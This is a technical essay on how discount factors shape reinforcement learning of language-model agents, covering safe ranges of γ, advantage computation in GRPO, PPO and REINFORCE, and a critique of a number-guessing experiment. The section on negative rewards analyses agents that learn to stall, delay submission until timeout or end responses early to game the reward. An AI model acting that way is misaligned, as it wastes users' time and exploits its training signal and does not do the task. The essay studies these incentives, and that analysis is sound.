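Language models in training resemble the infinite family, because their probabilities can vary continuously. Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by considering the model as deployed, when it always picks its most likely next token. With a limited vocabulary and length, there are only finitely many such deterministic policies, though the number is enormous. Their theorem identifies the best deployed policy, but it does not prove that training the sampling version of the model leads to that policy.

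### Why the safe range depends on the task

Grand-Clément and Petrik call the lower end of the safe range the *Blackwell discount factor*. Above it, every policy that is best for the discounted return is also Blackwell optimal. It is 0.915 in the three-policy example, but it depends on which policies are available. Without the 2-step policy, any γ between 0 and 1 would be safe. If the 2-step policy succeeded 99% of the time instead of 90%, γ would have to be above 0.992. Making the 2-step policy more accurate therefore narrows the safe range, but it also reduces the accuracy lost by choosing that policy.

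How much accuracy a discount gives up also depends on the task. Freire and Delgado prove that for two given policies with different success probabilities, a γ close enough to 1 favors the more successful one, but that for any γ fixed in advance, there is a task in which it favors the less successful one. For example, at γ = 0.999, a policy that always succeeds but takes 11 more turns scores lower than one that succeeds 99% of the time.

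Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a formula that calculates a safe value of γ from the size of the task. It works for any finite task with rational probabilities and rewards, but it is extremely conservative. For a task with three states, no randomness in its transitions and rewards of 0 or 1, it requires γ to be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 1, which standard 64-bit arithmetic would round to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves such bounds considerably. A value very close to 1 is sometimes necessary, however, because the paper also cites tasks with n states in which the gap between 1 and the true threshold is of the order of 2^(−n/3). These are worst cases built for proofs, and the threshold for a typical search task may be much lower.

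Trying out a few discount factors is more practical, but a choice that is best at both low and high values of γ can be worse in between. In one example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an action is best when γ is below 0.25, worse than another between 0.25 and 0.5, and best again above that, apart from a tie at 0.75. Their example uses negative rewards, but the same can happen when only success is rewarded. Suppose one policy succeeds at turn 1 with probability 0.2 and at turn 3 with probability 0.31, while another succeeds at turn 2 with probability 0.5. The first is more accurate overall, and it has the higher return except when γ is between about 0.73 and 0.88. So even if a strong discount doesn't reduce accuracy, a milder one might.

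### One discount for easy and hard questions

A training set normally contains many questions, and each can have its own safe range for γ. Ayoub and colleagues point out that, for a finite set, any γ above the highest of the individual thresholds is safe for every question. But a γ that high may give the agent little incentive to be quick on easy questions. Suppose that on a hard question the agent can either guess after 2 turns and be right 25% of the time, or work for 100 turns and be right 50% of the time. The longer attempt has the higher expected return only if γ is above 0.993. On an easy question that the agent always gets right, finishing in three turns instead of four at γ = 0.993 raises the return by only about 0.007.

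Even the highest individual threshold may not be enough, because one model has to answer all the questions. For example, two versions of a model might be tested on equal numbers of easy questions, which take 3 turns, and hard ones, which take 30.

| | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Version B | 95% | 34% | 64.5% |

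On each kind of question, both versions take equally long, so for either kind alone the more accurate one has the higher return at any γ. On the mixture, A has the higher return only when γ is above 0.993, because successes on hard questions come later and count for less. At γ = 0.95, a success after 30 turns is worth a quarter as much as one after 3. A discount can therefore shift a model's learning toward easy questions even when the model cannot finish any question sooner.

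In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) warn that discounting shortens the horizon over which rewards matter, so a model may not learn that a correct answer is worth reaching if the problem needs more reasoning than fits within that horizon. There is some evidence for this. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a lower discount factor on the correctness reward made a model quickly abandon approaches that did not seem to lead to an answer right away, and *ProCredit* reports that accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard tasks.

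Ayoub and colleagues choose γ by experiment, lowering it as far below 1 as they can while training accuracy still matches that of an undiscounted run. This kept accuracy roughly level in most of their tests on mathematics questions. But the average can stay level even when accuracy falls on hard questions, if it rises on easy ones. Another solution is to vary the incentive with difficulty. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a length penalty that is high for simple problems and minimal for complex ones, though using it requires some way to tell simple problems from complex ones.

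### When failure has a negative reward

So far a failed attempt has been worth 0. Some training programs instead give a wrong answer a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure costs 1, the undiscounted return is 2p − 1, which ranks policies exactly as p does. With a discount, the return becomes

J = p·γ^(L−1) − (1−p)·γ^(F−1),

where F is the turn at which failures occur. The discount now shrinks the penalty as well as the reward. At γ = 0.95, a failure on the first turn costs 1, but a failure on turn 50 costs only 0.08.

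An agent that expects to fail can therefore gain by stalling. Suppose it has a 30% chance of being right and can't improve it. Answering immediately is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while waiting until turn 50, the last allowed, to give the same answer is worth −0.03. Never answering is better still if there is no penalty for reaching the turn limit. The agent does best to stall when its chance of being right is below one half and to answer at once when it is above. If the penalty for a wrong answer is c instead of 1, the threshold is c/(1 + c), so a penalty of 0.5 puts it at one third.

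*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) reports similar behavior in a small network that controlled when it submitted a result. It delayed submitting until the task timed out, because submitting was sure to fail while other actions still earned some credit. The incentive to delay was the same, although it came from a particular way of assigning credit rather than from a discounted penalty.

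Some developers deliberately reward longer failures. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a method called AutoThink lowers the reward for correct responses as they get longer and raises it for incorrect ones. The aim is for the model to be brief when it succeeds and thorough when it is struggling. This makes sense if more work can still lead to the answer, but otherwise it encourages useless turns.

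A developer who wants a penalty without stalling can leave the penalty undiscounted. The return is then

J = p·γ^(L−1) − (1−p) = p·(1 + γ^(L−1)) − 1,

and the timing of a failure no longer matters. This also protects accuracy. At γ = 0.95, the policy that succeeds 80% of the time in 20 turns now beats the one that succeeds 60% of the time in 10, by 0.10 to −0.02. The factor in parentheses is always between 1 and 2, so a policy can't win on speed if it is less than half as accurate as its rival.

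Freire and Delgado propose a more general version, in which reaching the goal earns a fixed bonus K in addition to a bounded reward for low cost. If the bounded reward ranges from 0 to 1, a less successful policy can be preferred only if its success probability is more than K/(K+1) times that of the more successful one. With K = 9, favoring speed therefore lowers the success probability by at most a tenth of its value on any task. A plain discount sets no such limit, because the value of a success shrinks toward zero as attempts get longer.

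A per-turn penalty has the opposite effect on hopeless questions. Each turn lowers the return of a failed attempt, so the agent does best to give up immediately. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a model may learn to end its response early to limit the total penalty rather than solve the problem. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small per-step penalty as equivalent to discounting in their setting. Near the undiscounted limit, discounting and a per-turn penalty both put accuracy first, but they break ties differently. A per-turn penalty favors the policy with the shortest attempts, including failures, while a discount favors the one with the shortest successes.

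### Why failures can get longer without a discount

Fatemi and colleagues argue that negative rewards can lengthen responses even at γ = 1. Their argument concerns another parameter, λ (lambda), which PPO uses to calculate advantages. The error at each token is the change in the critic's prediction from that token to the next or, at the last token, the difference between the prediction and the final reward. A token's advantage is the sum of the errors from that token onward, each multiplied by λ once for every token of distance. λ therefore determines how far back an error at the end affects the update, without changing what a late reward is worth, as γ does.

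At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the final error has almost no effect on tokens more than 100 positions earlier. The weights on that error add up to about 1/(1 − λ) = 20, however long the response is. PPO then averages over the T tokens, so if the final error is R and the other errors are small, the average advantage is about 20·R/T. This is 0.04·R for a response of 500 tokens and 0.02·R for one of 1,000. A longer response is therefore reinforced less per token if it is correct and penalized less per token if it is wrong. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors short responses when the reward is positive and long ones when it is negative.

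To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it always failed, so every attempt earned −0.5. During training, the responses grew longer and the loss, which PPO minimizes, fell. This fits the argument but doesn't settle it, because the theorem compares the sizes of losses and doesn't prove that training will lengthen responses. The experiment also covered only one model and four problems.

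At γ = 1, a wrong answer that earns −0.5 has the same return whether it is short or long, so this pressure toward length comes from the training method, not the objective. Fatemi and colleagues recommend using λ rather than γ to encourage brevity, partly because a discount forces the critic's predictions to change from step to step, which may make training worse. But λ doesn't change the objective, so at γ = 1 fast and slow successes still have the same return.

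## How discounting enters the training update, or drops out of it

Setting γ below 1 gives an agent an incentive to finish quickly only if γ affects the advantages used in training. Some algorithms don't include γ, and others apply it but then nearly cancel its effect. Most of the rest apply it in a way that doesn't quite match the discounted objective.

Suppose an agent attempts the same question three times, answering correctly after 2 turns, correctly after 4 turns and wrongly after 4 turns. At γ = 0.9, four ways of calculating credit give the following values for each turn.

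| Method | Correct after 2 turns | Correct after 4 turns | Wrong after 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-level returns | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.73, 0.81, 0.90, 1.00 | 0 at every turn |
| Turn-level returns, normalized | 0.83, 1.05 | 0.44, 0.62, 0.83, 1.05 | −1.21 at every turn |
| Standard GRPO | 0.71 at every turn | 0.71 at every turn | −1.41 at every turn |
| GRPO with a discounted score | 0.91 at every turn | 0.48 at every turn | −1.39 at every turn |

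### REINFORCE with turn-level returns

Liu and colleagues train their agents with a variant of REINFORCE that treats each response as one action. The program runs the agent until it has collected a fixed number of turns, and then calculates the discounted return Gₜ of each one. It pools the returns of all the turns in the batch, across all tasks, and normalizes them:

Âₜ = (Gₜ − mean of all returns) / (standard deviation of all returns).

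Every token in a response gets the advantage of its turn. Liu and colleagues call this step return batch normalization. The second row of the table shows the result for a batch of only the three attempts.

Liu and colleagues found that an agent trained on raw returns failed to learn to use its tools, and they suspect this was because failed attempts produced no negative updates. They also tried a reward of −1 for wrong answers, which they say leaves the optimal policy unchanged in theory. That is true at γ = 1, but with a discount, a negative reward can make stalling worthwhile. In their question-answering runs, which used γ = 0.9, the negative reward led to too many searches. Stalling may explain this, but they did not test it.

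A turn-level return measures how soon success followed a turn, not how useful the turn was. In the perfume example with γ = 0.9, the redundant third search would have a return of 0.90, while the second search, which found the answer, would have only 0.81. Discounting still discourages the redundant search, because an attempt that answers at turn 3 instead has a return of 1 at that turn. Over many attempts, training reinforces answering at turn 3 more strongly than searching again, so the probability of another search falls.

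### PPO with a critic, and the difference between γ and λ

PPO makes the same comparison directly, using the critic's predictions. If V(hₜ) is the predicted return from turn t, the error at that turn is

δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ).

After the last turn, V is 0. The advantage is the weighted sum of the errors, with weights that now include γ as well as λ:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

This formula is called generalized advantage estimation. Only γ appears in the error itself.

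Suppose an agent already knows the correct answer. Half the time it answers at once, and half the time it searches once more first. At γ = 0.9, an accurate critic predicts 0.5·1 + 0.5·0.9 = 0.95. Answering at once has an advantage of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and searching has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05. At γ = 1, the critic predicts 1 and both advantages are zero, whatever λ is.

If the critic is accurate, the later errors average zero, so λ does not change the average advantage. λ sets how much the program relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the advantage uses the critic's next prediction in place of later rewards. This makes it less noisy, but wrong if the critic is wrong. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel and the advantage is Gₜ − V(hₜ), where Gₜ is based on the rewards the agent received.

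While the critic is still inaccurate, λ can have the same effect as a discount. If the critic predicts 0 everywhere, the only nonzero error is at the last turn, and the advantage is (γλ)^(T−t)·R. Training with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 then gives each turn the same credit as training with γ = 0.95 and λ = 1. This effect of λ disappears as the critic learns, but the effect of γ remains.

Liu and colleagues treat each turn as one step in PPO, with λ = 0.95 throughout and γ = 0.9 for games and question answering. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, treat each token as a step. Their program places each reward on the token that ends a response, and the critic's predictions pass credit back to the earlier tokens. In a text adventure game, lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 with the other listed settings unchanged reduced the success rate from 78%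 to 66%, and they chose γ = 1. A discount of 0.99 per token shrinks a reward 500 tokens away to less than 1% of its value, so the result is weak evidence about a discount of 0.99 per turn.

### Whether GRPO can use a discount

Standard GRPO gives each correct attempt in the table an advantage of 0.71 because it compares undiscounted total rewards. Liu and colleagues therefore consider it incompatible with γ < 1.

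*ProCredit* attributes a similar view to Wang and Ammanabrolu, but their paper doesn't argue for it. The paper defines the agent's objective as a discounted sum of rewards and compares GRPO with PPO and other algorithms. Its case against γ < 1 rests on the PPO experiment just described, which was about performance rather than compatibility.

Liu and colleagues are right about the standard formula, which has no turn-level return to discount. However, GRPO only needs a score for each attempt, and that score can contain γ. Ayoub and colleagues use

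R(τ) = γ^K · (reward for correctness) + (reward for formatting),

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They then train with GRPO, and note that other policy-gradient algorithms would also work with this score. With turns instead of tokens, the corresponding score is γ^(T−1)·R. Its average over attempts is J, so a discount in the score expresses the same objective as a discount on returns.

Ayoub and colleagues leave the formatting reward undiscounted so that the model keeps producing the required structure, and they exclude the tokens of the final answer from K. When they discounted the whole response, the model sometimes dropped required tags or shortened the answer, for example by leaving zeros off long numbers. They also penalize the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, because they found that discounting can otherwise make the model stop early and lose its ability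 to reason.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. When every attempt succeeds, this almost removes the effect of the discount's size. Write ε for 1 − γ. For a small ε, a success after T turns scores about 1 − ε(T − 1), so its distance from the group mean is about −ε(T − T̄), where T̄ is the average number of turns. The standard deviation of the scores is about ε times that of the turn counts, σ_T. The advantage is therefore

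Â ≈ −ε(T − T̄) / (ε·σ_T) = (T̄ − T) / σ_T,

and ε cancels.

For four successful episodes of 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns, the mean length T̄ is 12.5 turns and the standard deviation σ_T is about 5.59. For any γ close to 1, the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, respectively.

| γ | Advantages with division | Advantages with only the mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | +1.34, +0.44, −0.45, −1.34 | +0.007, +0.002, −0.002, −0.007 |
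| 0.99 | +1.36, +0.42, −0.47, −1.32 | +0.068, +0.021, −0.024, −0.066 |
| 0.9 | +1.54, +0.18, −0.62, −1.10 | +0.304, +0.036, −0.123, −0.217 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If the program divides by the standard deviation, lowering γ from 1 to 0.999 creates a strong preference for speed in such groups, and lowering it further mainly changes how that preference is distributed among the attempts. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the preference fades when γ is extremely close to 1.) If the program only subtracts the mean, the preference grows gradually as γ falls from 1. The same is true of the leave-one-out method (RLOO), which subtracts the average score of the other attempts without dividing.

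Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify a trivial difference. Suppose four correct attempts take 5, 5, 5 and 6 turns. With γ just below 1, the 6-turn attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. A wrong answer gets the same −1.73 in an undiscounted group where the other three answers are correct, so training discourages one extra turn as strongly as it discourages an error.

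When a group mixes successes and failures, most of the variation in scores comes from correctness, so the discount keeps roughly its original size. Take two successes, after 5 and 20 turns, and two failures:

| γ | Success after 5 turns | Success after 20 turns | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.999 | +1.01 | +0.98 | −1.00 |
| 0.99 | +1.14 | +0.84 | −0.99 |
| 0.9 | +1.70 | −0.23 | −0.73 |

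At γ = 0.999, the fast success's advantage is only 0.03 higher than the slow one's, compared with 2.68 in the group of four successes. At γ = 0.9, the slow success falls below the group mean, so the update makes a correct attempt less likely. If a group contains only one success, the discount cancels out. In a group of four, that success gets an advantage of +1.73 whether it took 2 turns or 40, because discounting scales its score, the group mean and the standard deviation by the same factor.

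Standard GRPO with a discounted score therefore pushes hardest for speed on questions that the model usually gets right. This may be useful, since the model can probably solve those questions in fewer turns. But it weakens the guarantee that a γ close enough to 1 prioritizes accuracy over speed. The guarantee applies to the objective J, but GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which changes how much each group contributes to the update.

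For example, suppose an agent takes a shortcut in half its attempts. The shortcut saves one turn but fails 2% of the time, while the longer route always succeeds. For γ very close to 1, J is higher for the longer route. But in groups of eight attempts, about 92% of the groups contain no failure. In those groups, the shortcut gets an advantage of about +1 and the longer route about −1, however mild the discount. The remaining groups favor the longer route, but they are too rare to compensate. Training would therefore reinforce the shortcut, even though it is less reliable.

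The discount's size still matters, and Ayoub and colleagues found that a smaller γ produced shorter responses. One possible reason is that many groups contain failures. Another is that even a γ of 0.999 discounts the reward substantially over several hundred tokens, so the approximation behind the cancellation no longer holds. Differences in the formatting reward also add variation that does not depend on γ.

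Return batch normalization also divides by a standard deviation, but computes it over the whole batch. As long as the batch contains failures on some tasks, the standard deviation stays large, and a fast success on an easy task gets only a slightly larger advantage than a slow one. Once nearly every attempt in the batch succeeds, the standard deviation shrinks and the division again magnifies differences in speed.

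### Comparing turn-level returns within a group

Some methods keep GRPO's comparison between attempts at the same question but apply it to turn-level returns. Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, train a web research agent that keeps a running report instead of its full history. At each turn it sees only the question, the report, its last action and the result. Each turn can thus serve as a separate training example, with the reward

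rₜ = γ^(T−t)·R.

The program pools the returns of all turns from all attempts at one question, then subtracts their mean from each return and divides by their standard deviation. If a batch has only one question, this gives the same advantages as return batch normalization.

In this method, too, the size of a mild discount cancels out when all attempts succeed. The four successes of 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns give a pool of 50 turns. The number of turns still to go averages 7 across the pool, with a standard deviation of about 5.2. When γ is close to 1, a turn with d turns still to go gets an advantage of about (7 − d)/5.2. The last turn of every attempt therefore gets +1.35, while the first turn gets +0.58 in the 5-turn attempt and −2.31 in the 20-turn attempt. In the 20-turn attempt, the first 12 turns get negative advantages and the last 7 get positive ones.

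These values partly reflect a turn's position, because earlier turns usually have more turns ahead of them. Subtracting the same number from the values of all possible responses in a situation doesn't change the average direction of the update, so the position effect mostly adds noise. The useful information comes from comparing the four attempts, which all begin from the same question. The opening responses that led to quicker success get higher advantages.

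*ProCredit* gives each turn the sum of two advantages. The first is GRPO's, which standardizes undiscounted scores across whole attempts at the task. The second is the turn's return minus the mean over all turns of all attempts at the task, without dividing by the standard deviation. *ProCredit* recommends γ = 1 but also tests the method with a discount. If the final outcome is the only reward and all four attempts succeed, the first advantage is zero at any γ, so only the second can reward speed. At γ = 0.99, it is +0.03 for the first turn of the 5-turn attempt and −0.11 for the first turn of the 20-turn attempt. At γ = 0.999, both values are about a tenth as large, so the strength of the incentive still depends on γ. *ProCredit* calls the loss of credit for early turns in longer attempts a "length tax".

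According to *ProCredit*, GiGPO narrows the comparison to turns that start in the same environment state in different attempts. If one attempt answers from a given state and another searches again first, comparing their discounted returns directly shows the penalty for the extra search. But if a state appears only once, the turn that starts there is alone in its group, so its return equals the group mean and its turn-level advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues point out that GiGPO reduces to whole-attempt GRPO when all observations are unique, and the discount then drops out. A search agent's attempts all start from the same question, but differently worded queries can return different passages, so later states may rarely match.

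### The weighting factor that most programs drop

Multiplying each response by Gₜ gives the exact policy gradient only at γ = 1. For the discounted objective, the exact formula is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γ^(t−1) · Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ].

The return Gₜ discounts the reward back to turn t, and the extra factor γ^(t−1) discounts it the rest of the way to the first turn. With a single reward R at the final turn T, the two multiply to give γ^(t−1)·γ^(T−t)·R = γ^(T−1)·R, which is the same for every turn of an attempt. In a 20-turn success at γ = 0.9, every turn should therefore have a weight of 0.14. Without the extra factor, the weight rises from 0.14 at the first turn to 1 at the last.

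*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, and found that all eight leave out the explicit factor. Only one of the eight corresponding papers mentions this. The updates of Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *ProCredit* also omit the factor.

The tree-search simulations of Yang, Huang and colleagues keep the discount factor in the update. Their program weights each move by the later rewards, discounted from the start of the search rather than from the move itself. With γ = 0.9 and a tree with three leaves, every move in a successful search of 1, 3 or 5 steps gets a weight of 1, 0.81 or 0.66, respectively. Before normalization, the method of Liu and colleagues would give the first move the same weight but would always give the last move a weight of 1. The experiments on the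 two tasks therefore also use different updates.

A discounted score for the whole attempt also includes the missing factor, because it gives every turn γ^(T−1)·R. If GRPO only subtracts the group mean from this score, its updates follow the exact gradient of J on average. Dividing by each group's standard deviation breaks this equivalence. GRPO can thus follow the discounted objective more closely than many methods with turn-level returns, although its updates are noisier because they don't separate the contributions of different turns.

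Dropping the factor gives late turns more influence. Suppose an agent already knows the answer at turn 15. At γ = 0.9, answering immediately scores 0.1 higher than searching once more if the update discounts from the current turn, but only 0.02 higher if it discounts from the first turn. Without the factor, the update therefore discourages a needless search as strongly late in an attempt as early. Dropping the factor also preserves more of the learning signal from hard questions. At γ = 0.95, the final answer in a 30-turn success has a weight of 1 instead of 0.23, although the first turn's weight is still 0.23.

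If a model could adjust its behavior separately in every situation, the factor would not change which response is best in any of them. But a language model uses the same parameters at every turn, so an update for one turn also affects its behavior at others, and the relative weights of the updates matter.

Nota and Thomas prove that the update without the factor γᵗ, with steps counted from t = 0, need not be the gradient of any objective. In their two-step example, the agent continues with probability p₁ and then chooses correctly with probability p₂, so the discounted objective is J = γ·p₁·p₂. The exact gradient contains γ in the updates for both choices. Without the factor γᵗ, γ remains in the first update but disappears from the second. For any smooth function of two parameters, changing the first parameter must affect the slope in the second exactly as much as changing the second affects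 the slope in the first. Here the two effects differ by a factor of γ, so no function has these updates as its gradient. This causes no harm in the example, since both updates still make success more likely.

In another example from Nota and Thomas, the mismatch leads to the worst possible policy. One parameter controls the choice between A and B at every step, and γ = 0. At the first step, A earns 1 and B loses 1. At the second, A loses 2 and B earns 2, but A then leads to a reward of 100 and B to a loss of 100. Always choosing A is best under both the discounted and the undiscounted objective. The exact discounted gradient ignores the second step and favors A. Without the factor, the update gives the second step full weight but still considers only immediate rewards. These are larger at the second step than at the first, so training moves toward always choosing B. They note that long tasks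 allow similar examples at γ = 0.99 or higher. Their example relies on penalties and intermediate rewards, so it does not show that an agent rewarded only for a correct final answer would fail in this way.

They also show that the update without the factor equals the exact gradient plus an extra term for each later turn, weighted by 1 − γ. Each extra term improves the discounted return from the situation the agent has reached, but doesn't account for whether the agent should have avoided that situation. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) likewise finds that removing the factor neglects how a change of policy changes the situations the agent encounters. In a 20-turn attempt, the 19 later turns have a combined weight of 1.9 at γ = 0.9 and 0.19 at γ = 0.99, compared with 1 for the exact gradient.

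*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) instead treats the update without the factor as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted objective. This interpretation suits a developer who lowers γ to reduce noise and considers any resulting preference for speed an error. A developer who wants a faster agent uses the discount to create that preference. The update still favors speed without the factor, because an earlier success gives the preceding turns a higher discounted return.

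Nota and Thomas's proof does not cover everything a practical program does. PPO, for example, collects a batch of attempts and then improves a temporary objective calculated from that batch, and that objective does have a gradient. Their result concerns the course of training, as the policy and the situations it encounters change together. They acknowledge that methods without the factor have worked well in practice, and call the reason an open question.

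## The number-guessing experiment

The claim that a discount is necessary for efficient search rests largely on one experiment with the 1-to-50 guessing game. Liu and colleagues conclude from it that "the optimal search algorithm is only recovered when setting γ<1". The experiment shows that γ can greatly change what an agent learns, but it does not explain why.

### The training runs

The agent was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues trained it for 500 steps per run using REINFORCE with return batch normalization, the turn-level method described in the previous section. Their published training command for this game uses batches of 128 turns. Because the batch size counts turns and not games, a slow agent learns from far fewer outcomes per batch. An agent that halves the range with each guess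 plays about 26 games per batch, while one that uses all 50 turns plays two or three.

Liu and colleagues plotted the average number of turns and the return for different values of the discount factor γ. Lower values led to fewer turns, and the average approached 5.6, which they call the optimum and say can be achieved only through binary search. However, an agent that halved the range in half of its games and guessed randomly among the remaining possible numbers in the other half would average 5.52. An average near 5.6 therefore shows that the agent used the replies, but not that it always halved the range.

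In their discussion of the results, Liu and colleagues mention two values of γ, 0.9 and 0.999, but no run at exactly 1. They also don't say there how many random seeds each setting had, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference was due to chance. They compared discount factors only for this model and this game, and trained agents on other games with γ fixed at 0.9.

The closest thing to an undiscounted run is in a separate benchmark, where GRPO, which had no discount, performed poorly on the guessing game. GRPO also gave every turn of a game the same credit, and Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to this. The benchmark results can't separate the effect of shared credit from the effect of having no discount.

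### Two example games

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of γ with one game from each of two trained agents. The agent trained at γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23. After each reply it chose a number in the middle of the remaining range, a method it called "binary search" in its reasoning. After the fifth reply, only 22 was left.

The agent trained at γ = 0.999 guessed 14 and then 22, and the hidden number was higher both times. On its tenth turn it guessed 39, which it had already tried. It then reasoned that the number was between 37 and 50 and chose 38. That range was too wide, because the reply to its earlier guess of 39 must have ruled out either everything above 39 or everything below it. The agent was overlooking that reply.

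Liu and colleagues say that this agent failed because it had no incentive to finish early. But γ = 0.999 does give a small incentive, since a win on turn 5 is worth 0.996 and a win on turn 11 is worth 0.990. Halving is the best strategy at both discount factors, so the difference between the two agents must come from how well training found that strategy.

### The turn limit and the reward for a near miss

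According to the second example's heading, the agent exhausted all 10 trials, but the prompt allows 50 turns. The game fits a limit of 50 better, because the environment requested another guess after the tenth and the agent gave one. If the limit was 50, the example shows a slow game still in progress rather than a failed one.

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the figure of 10 may come from another version of the game. The project's documentation, Axon-RL's *Environments*, lists easy, hard and random variants, and users can also set the limit.

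The reward is also more complicated than 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, a textbook first released in 2024 and updated since, gives the rules with reference to the public code:

- A correct guess within the turn limit earns 1.
- If the agent runs out of turns, it earns 1 − d/(n_max − n_min), where d is the distance between its last guess and the hidden number, and n_min and n_max are the ends of the range.
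- A response that does not contain a readable guess costs 0.1.

Murphy mentions no penalty for repeating a guess, although the environment's reply indicates when a guess is repeated. In the 1-to-50 game, an agent that runs out of turns when its guess is only one number away therefore earns 1 − 1/49, or 0.98, almost as much as for a win. The discount determines how much this partial reward is worth, as the following table shows for a 50-turn limit.

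| Outcome | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win on turn 5 | 0.656 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Win on turn 11 | 0.349 | 0.990 | 1 |
| No win in 50 turns, last guess off by one | 0.006 | 0.933 | 0.980 |

An agent runs out of turns in this game only if it wastes guesses. At γ = 0.9, an agent that does so loses nearly the whole reward. At γ = 0.999, one that ends up close still gets more than 93% of the maximum. The near-miss reward may therefore have contributed to the poor play at γ = 0.999 by leaving the agent with little reason to win. If the code penalizes repeated guesses, this effect would be smaller.

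### Indifference to speed or a weak signal

The lack of an incentive for speed under an undiscounted objective would explain why an agent wins slowly, but not why it fails to win. Strictly, that incentive is absent only at γ = 1.

The other explanation is that the preference exists at γ = 0.999 but is too weak for the agent to learn amid larger differences in reward. The penalty for one unreadable response is 0.1, which equals the loss from about 105 turns of delay at γ = 0.999 but from only one turn at γ = 0.9.

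With normalization, the strength of the signal depends on whether the batch contains losses. Suppose a batch contains five games won in 5 turns and five won in 15. The opening guesses of the faster games get a higher advantage than those of the slower ones. Now add one lost game that lasted 50 turns and ended ten numbers away from the target, for a reward of 0.80. The table shows the gap in advantage between the opening guesses of the fast and slow wins.

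| Games in the batch | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten wins | 1.73 | 2.28 |
| Ten wins and one loss | 1.36 | 0.10 |

When every game is won, the gap is at least as large at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.9. A single loss nearly erases the gap at γ = 0.999 but hardly changes it at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.999, an agent that still loses some games would therefore get little guidance about speed until it stopped losing. If this explanation is right, the agent should learn halving late, perhaps after more than 500 steps, rather than never.

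A weak signal also fits the repeated guess better than indifference does. At γ = 0.999, every turn of an 11-turn win has a return between 0.990 and 1, so a wasted guess gets almost the same credit as a useful one. At γ = 0.9, the returns range from 0.35 to 1.

Yang, Huang and colleagues prove that a small transformer trained on hidden trees learns not to repeat moves even without a discount. In their task, however, a repeated move ends the attempt with no reward. In the guessing game, a repeated guess wastes only one of 50 turns, and many games can still be won.

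### Comparisons that would tell them apart

The simplest test would be to train the agent at γ = 0.9, 0.999 and 1, with several seeds each, first with the original batches and then with much larger ones. Larger batches average out more of the noise without changing the objective. If they led to halving at γ = 0.999 but not at γ = 1, the original agent probably failed because the signal was weak, and some preference for speed would still be necessary. If they also led to halving at γ = 1, a discount would not be necessary in this game. The near-miss reward should be zero in these runs, and the share of games won should be reported separately from the number of turns.

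A second test could separate two effects of lowering γ. It makes faster wins more valuable, and it also gives later turns more credit than earlier ones. Each can occur without the other:

| | Same credit for every turn | More credit for later turns |
|---|---|---|
| **No preference for speed** | REINFORCE at γ = 1 | PPO at γ = 1 and λ = 0.9 |
| **Preference for speed** | Every turn gets 0.9^(T−1) for a win at turn T | REINFORCE at γ = 0.9 |

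The critic for the PPO runs would need training beforehand so that λ does not act like a discount. If the agent learned halving in both bottom-row settings and in neither top-row setting, the likely cause would be the preference for speed. If it learned halving only in the right-hand column, the likely cause would be the distribution of credit.

Such runs would take fairly little compute. Liu and colleagues report that their experiments finished in about a day on eight A100 GPUs. No published replication appears to make either comparison or repeat the original runs at several values of γ.

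### Other guessing games

Murphy's experiment is the closest to a replication. It used the easy version of the same game, in which the hidden number is between 1 and 10 and the agent has four turns. He trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a larger model that already followed instructions, for 20 steps of 32 games each at γ = 0.9. The average reward rose from 0.8 to 1.0, and the average response shrank from about 900 tokens to 500.

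The number of turns, however, stayed around 3 throughout. Murphy explains that the model already knew binary search, which averages 2.9 guesses on ten numbers. The discount could therefore hardly make it faster, and he ran no other value of γ for comparison. The initial reward of 0.8 is also weak evidence of how often the model won. An agent that always guessed 3, 4, 6 and 5, ignoring the replies, would win 40% of the games but average a reward of 0.77 because near misses are also rewarded.

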